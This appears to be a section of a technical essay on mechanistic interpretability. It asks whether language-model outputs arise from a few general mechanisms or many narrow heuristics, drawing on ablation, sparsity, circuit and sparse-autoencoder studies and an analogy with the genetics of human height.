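Suppose half the runs acquire one part that raises the score by Δ, and everything else adds Gaussian variation with standard deviation σ. The histogram has two peaks only if Δ is greater than 2σ. That part then contributes a variance of Δ²/4, which is greater than σ² and so more than half of the total. The effective number of contributions is therefore below four, no matter how many parts exist. A long tail implies no such limit, because a million rules that rarely fire can produce a long tail.

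The calculation counts things that vary independently from run to run, so the decisive part could be large or complex. If a thousand rules helped one another during training, so that each run learned nearly all of them or nearly none, the distribution would also have two peaks. The calculation is also based on differences between networks, so it is little help in determining how many parts a successful network uses on one input.

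The scoring method can also create two peaks. If a network gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.9, the whole answer is right only 1.5% of the time, but this rises to 67% at 0.99 and 96% at 0.999. The scores of a single cluster of slightly different networks could therefore split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues checked for this by using the largest loss on any digit, which has no cut-off, and the runs still formed two groups. That makes an artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a smooth change of scale can also add or remove a peak.

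They then looked at larger models. Training these from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing.

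The loss on MMLU also had two peaks at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). But the lower group had failed to learn how to format a valid answer, so we can infer little from the two peaks about how the model stores or uses its knowledge of the subjects.

In another experiment, the peaks came from two competing rules. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they consistently applied the simpler rule. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. The networks at both peaks had therefore learned a rule, and they differed in which rule dominated.

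By contrast, the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single, nearly symmetrical peak. A sum over many separate abilities would have this shape even if the distribution for each ability had two peaks, so runs with similar overall loss can still differ greatly in individual abilities.

### How well simple heuristics predict a model's output

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked how much of a model's behaviour simple heuristics can account for. They studied 1,418 saved copies of language models from throughout training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but they also included two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They compared the probability that each model gave to a word in a sentence with three quantities:

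- the word's overall frequency;
- its 5-gram probability, an estimate of how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text;
- its similarity in meaning to the earlier words in the sentence.

They fitted the logarithm of the model's probability as a weighted sum of these quantities, using logarithms for the first two. At its best, early in training, the sum explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. After the first few dozen steps (up to 128 in the smallest model), it always explained at least half. The fit was almost as good on words not used in the fitting.

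In every model, word frequency became important first, and then its influence declined as that of the 5-gram probability grew. The fit was best when the influence of frequency peaked, so the 98% figure describes a model that has learned little beyond which words are common.

Explaining half the variance also leaves large errors. If the log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 3, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of 2.1, so the predicted probability of a typical word would be off by a factor of about eight. The sum could account well for the difference between common and rare words and still fail to predict whether a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".

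The results don't show that the models compute these three quantities. Common words and familiar phrases are more likely to come next, so any good predictor's probabilities would correlate with these quantities, whatever its method. Other researchers have found circuits for pairs of adjacent words in Pythia models, which is more direct evidence that such heuristics exist.

Late in training, the fit declined most in the largest models, which already outperformed the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues think these models were using more complex cues by then. The three heuristics therefore describe a model's output least well when it is most capable, though more elaborate heuristics could explain the rest as easily as a general mechanism.

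## Which measurements could tell the two accounts apart?

A logit is a sum, and the two accounts differ about its terms. A histogram of the logit shows only how the sum is distributed, but researchers can measure the terms directly because they can read and change any number inside the network.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The model computes a logit by comparing the final residual-stream vector, divided by a number s that depends on its length, with token t's stored vector uₜ. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and writes along the direction wⱼ, its contribution to the logit is

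cⱼ = aⱼ(uₜ·wⱼ)/s,

with any learned scales folded into uₜ. The contributions of all the parts add up exactly to the logit, provided we keep s at its measured value. Raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing, so it is usually better to split the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome".

The effective number of contributions is defined by variances, which a single input doesn't have. We can put squared contributions in their place:

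effective number on one input = (c₁² + … + cₙ²)² / (c₁⁴ + … + cₙ⁴).

Suppose ten parts together put "Paris" 10 ahead of "Rome". If each contributes 1, the effective number is 10²/10 = 10. If one contributes 5.5 and the other nine 0.5 each, it is 32.5²/915.6, or about 1.15. Using absolute sizes instead of squares would make the second figure 3.1, so anyone who reports an effective number has to say which version they used.

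Large contributions can also cancel. Suppose one part adds 30, another subtracts 29 and nine more add 1 each. The total is 10 and the effective number is 2, even though the two large parts together add only 1. Nearly constant offsets, such as massive activations, can distort this number too, but we can remove them by first subtracting each part's average over many inputs.

Comparing the effective number on one input with the effective number across many inputs can separate narrow rules from a general mechanism, which a long-tailed histogram can't do. If a network has a thousand narrow rules and exactly one fires on any input, the effective number is 1 on each input but about 1,000 when computed from variances across inputs. For a single general mechanism, both figures are 1. For a thousand equal rules that all contribute every time, both are 1,000.

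Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that the true-or-false verdicts of four chat models depended heavily on one or two neurons. They gave the models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measured the margin by which the right verdict's logit exceeded the wrong one's. In Llama 3 8B, replacing a single neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement cut the margin, summed over both statements, from 7.78 to 3.67, or by 53%. Doing the same to two neurons in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models cut it by 54% to 57%.

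These percentages overstate the neurons' share, because a swap reverses a contribution instead of removing it. If contributions add, swapping every part of the model would turn 7.78 into −7.78, a fall of 200%, so a fall of 53% is about a quarter of the total. That is still a huge share for one of roughly 459,000 feedforward neurons. But thousands of separate facts could feed into the same neuron, so this result supports the few-mechanisms account less than the share suggests.

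### Concentration

If a model's output on each input depends mostly on a few of its parts, the model should keep working when we delete the rest. TEAL, a method from Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, sets the smallest activations throughout a model to zero, choosing them separately for each token. The table shows their results for two Llama 3 models, with scores averaged over six tests.

| Activations set to zero | 8B perplexity | 8B score | 70B perplexity | 70B score |
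|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.87 | 68.1 | 2.93 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 5.94 | 67.7 | 3.02 | 80.2 |
| 40% | 6.21 | 66.2 | 3.52 | 79.3 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 63.4 | 4.30 | 78.3 |
| 65% | 9.06 | 52.6 | 6.29 | 73.1 |

The losses are small when up to 40% of the activations are removed, then grow quickly. Even with 65% removed, more than a thousand activations remain per vector. The results rule out the idea that every activation matters equally on every token, but they are compatible with thousands of active heuristics.

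Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned much more heavily, keeping only a few dozen neurons per layer of Gemma 3 4B. Their pruned model beat transcoders after a linear correction, but without the correction, the error in the blocks' output was larger than the variance of that output. The correction uses a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix for each layer. It can only apply a linear transformation to the surviving neurons' output and add a constant, so it can't restore information that only the deleted neurons held.

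The result supports strong concentration, but "a few dozen" is the number of neurons in one layer. At 64 neurons per layer, the model's 34 layers use 2,176 neurons on each token, or 0.6% of the total.

The computation for a specific task can be more concentrated than this. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match those neurons, accuracy on additions fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

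### Additivity

To test whether parts act independently, we can remove them separately and together. Write Δ(A) for the fall in a logit margin when we remove part A. The interaction between A and B is

I = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

Take two parts that together supply a margin of 3. The sign of the interaction depends on how they work together.

| Relation between the parts | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
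|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Two steps of one procedure | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

The test should use logits, because the effects of independent rules add in the logits but not in the probabilities or the loss. An interaction measured in the probabilities or the loss may therefore come only from the formula that turns logits into probabilities.

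Much of the evidence comes from one small task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the name movers lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model, including activations, so a histogram of its activations can't reveal it.

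Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for single attention heads in several model families, though the repair was only partial. Self-repair makes ablation understate the importance of both the removed part and its backup, so a model with a few important parts and their backups can appear to consist of many unimportant ones.

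Ahmad and colleagues argue that much self-repair is not a response to damage. They varied the strength of the verdict neurons' signal and tracked later parts of the network whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. Of 81 such parts, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, even in the undamaged model. If a neuron adds 3 to a margin and a later part always subtracts a third of that, removing the neuron lowers the margin by 2 instead of 3, although the later part is still following the same rule. They could predict the size of this opposition moderately well from the weights alone, which supports their view. But they selected the parts by vocabulary, so the share that opposes the signal may differ in the rest of the network.

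In the name task, both accounts seem to hold. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports an interaction of 1.83 logits between the name movers and heads that suppress the right name, which is larger than the interaction between the name movers and their backups. But an additive model with one effect per head still explained 76% of the variance in results across new combinations of ablations.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a single head's score can be misleading. They ran GPT-2 small on the normal prompt and on one with three different names, and exchanged activations between the runs. Replacing one name mover's activation in the normal run lowered the margin by 0.29, but inserting its normal activation into the other run raised the margin by 2.58. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75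 from replacing only the 26 in the circuit. The other 118 heads raised the margin when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit's activations had been replaced.

They also found the pattern of a procedure with several steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to steer the name movers away from it. All 36 pairs with one head of each kind had negative interactions, which a bag of independent heuristics would not produce.

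Interactions between feedforward neurons may matter less. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that interactions looked like noise in 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3 4B, so adding the neurons' individual effects gave a first approximation of their joint effect. The test used only 16 prompts. But *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) describes two neurons in DNABERT-2, a DNA model, that each had little effect alone but interacted strongly. It calls this epistasis, the genetics term for interactions between genes.

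### Coherence

A single algorithm can consist of a hundred equal contributions, as in the idealised Pizza network, so measuring concentration or additivity can't show whether the parts follow a common rule. To test that, we can derive a proposed rule from one set of inputs and use it, unchanged, to predict the model's answers on others. The rule should be much shorter than a list of the answers. It should also predict the model's mistakes, because any method that solves the task will match the correct answers.

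Zhang, Geng and colleagues applied this last requirement to the name task in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). They tested the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

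Overall agreement can be high despite this failure because errors are rare. The model made 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a program that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of its errors.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues then searched for missing parts and added 63 combinations of a head and a text position to the 26-head circuit. On new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did less well. The name task seems to involve one strong mechanism and weaker influences that decide some of the close cases, so each account describes part of the behaviour.

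A prediction may fail because the circuit search is flawed, even if the model has a common rule. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found by existing search methods generalise poorly to data unlike those used to find them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) provides some positive evidence. Models tended to solve arithmetic problems in other number formats when they used the same circuit as for ordinary numerals. But the models' uncertainty about the answer predicted success at least as well, and the paper doesn't explain why the overlap between circuits matters.

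### Comparison with random networks

All these measurements need a baseline, because an untrained network can also look concentrated. In a feedforward block with random weights and 10,240 gated neurons, the activations have a kurtosis of 18 in the idealised case worked out earlier. Multiplying them by independent Gaussian output weights raises this to 54. For n contributions with mean zero and kurtosis K, the effective number on one input is about n/K, which here is about 190. Finding an effective number of 190 in a trained block of this size would therefore not show that training had concentrated anything.

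*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, stands for one concept. They often have a language model describe each latent, then test whether the description predicts where the latent is active.

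Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. When they replaced a trained model's token vectors with fresh random ones, the scores fell to near chance. Much of what the autoencoders find may therefore come from the text, since even a random network passes on information about which token it received.

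One measurement separated the trained models from the random copies. In the trained models, latents in deeper layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while latents in the random copies were mostly active on just one token or a few. Heap and colleagues take this as a rough sign of more abstract features. A count of interpretable features is weak evidence for either account unless it clearly exceeds the count for a random network.

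### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Even good autoencoders miss part of the activations. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents on an average token and left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B that left 15% unexplained. The unexplained part could hold thousands of weak heuristics, so a short list of active latents doesn't show that the model uses only a few parts.

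The variance a method leaves unexplained is a poor measure of how much of the model's computation it misses. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons left more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet gave predictions closer to the original model's.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one reason why an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a model's activations but miss nearly everything that affects the model's predictions. The paper splits each latent's contribution into a piece along the direction in which the activations vary most and a piece perpendicular to it. Removing the contributions of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2, one at a time, raised the loss by a total of 4.83. Removing only the pieces along the main direction raised it by 0.06, and removing only the perpendicular pieces raised it by 4.71. If the main direction held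 90% of the variance, an autoencoder could explain that 90% by getting one number per token right, even if it captured nothing else.

### How geneticists settled the question for height

Geneticists once faced a similar problem. Height among adults of one sex in one population follows a bell curve, but Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas had pointed to discrete factors. In 1918 Ronald Fisher reconciled the two by showing that many genes with small additive effects produce continuous variation. *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher’s infinitesimal model* describes the limit in which the number of genes goes to infinity.

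In this infinitesimal model, a trait is the sum of a genetic part G and an environmental part. For unrelated parents, a child's genetic part is

G(child) = ½G(mother) + ½G(father) + R,

where R is a Gaussian value with mean zero and half the population's genetic variance. R represents the chance in which copy of each gene a parent passes on. Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2023), in *The infinitesimal model with dominance*, proved that the model remains a valid limit when the two copies of a gene don't simply add.

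Height could follow something close to a bell curve even if only ten genes affected it. Suppose the ten genes have equal effects and each comes in two equally common versions. Each person inherits two copies of every gene, so the genetic part of height is a sum of 20 coin flips, with an excess kurtosis of −0.1. If a Gaussian environmental part supplies a fifth of the variance, the excess kurtosis of height is −0.064. With 10,000 genes it would be −0.000064. Distinguishing −0.064 from zero with any confidence would take about 23,000 people, and a slightly long-tailed environmental part could cancel it completely.

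Geneticists learned more by testing hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome one at a time. The first three such studies of height found 54 positions that explained about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. By 2010, 180 known positions explained about 10%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. In 2022, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* used data from 5.4 million people to identify 12,111 common variants, which explain about 40% of the variance among people of European ancestry. Twin studies put the total genetic share at about 80%, and *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* cites an estimate of about 70% from whole genomes.

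An average common variant therefore explains about 0.003% of the variance. If the standard deviation of height is 6.5 centimetres, such a variant with a frequency of one half changes height by about half a millimetre per copy. But Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, found a rare variant that changes height by 3.8 centimetres. About one person in 3,600 carries it, so it explains 0.01% of the variance. A histogram of heights would not have revealed this variant, which resembles a heuristic that rarely fires but has a large effect when it does.

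The comparison with networks fails partly because people inherit most genes nearly independently of one another, whereas a single input drives all of a network's parts at once, so their contributions are often correlated. In addition, most of the genetic variation in height is additive, while interactions in GPT-2 can be larger than the separate effects.

Genetic studies of this kind also detect only genes that vary between people. *Beyond Mendel* contrasts them with knockout experiments, which disable a gene and can show that a trait depends on it even if the gene barely varies. Massive activations are similar, since they hardly vary between texts but the model fails without them.

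A count of variants also doesn't give the number of biological mechanisms. Hawkes and colleagues confirmed 75 rarer height variants in a second group of people, and 73 of them lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a known common height variant. Only about 44% of the genome is that close to one, so rare and common variants probably often act through the same genes. Thousands of variants with small effects on height may act through far fewer growth processes, just as many neurons can carry out one algorithm.
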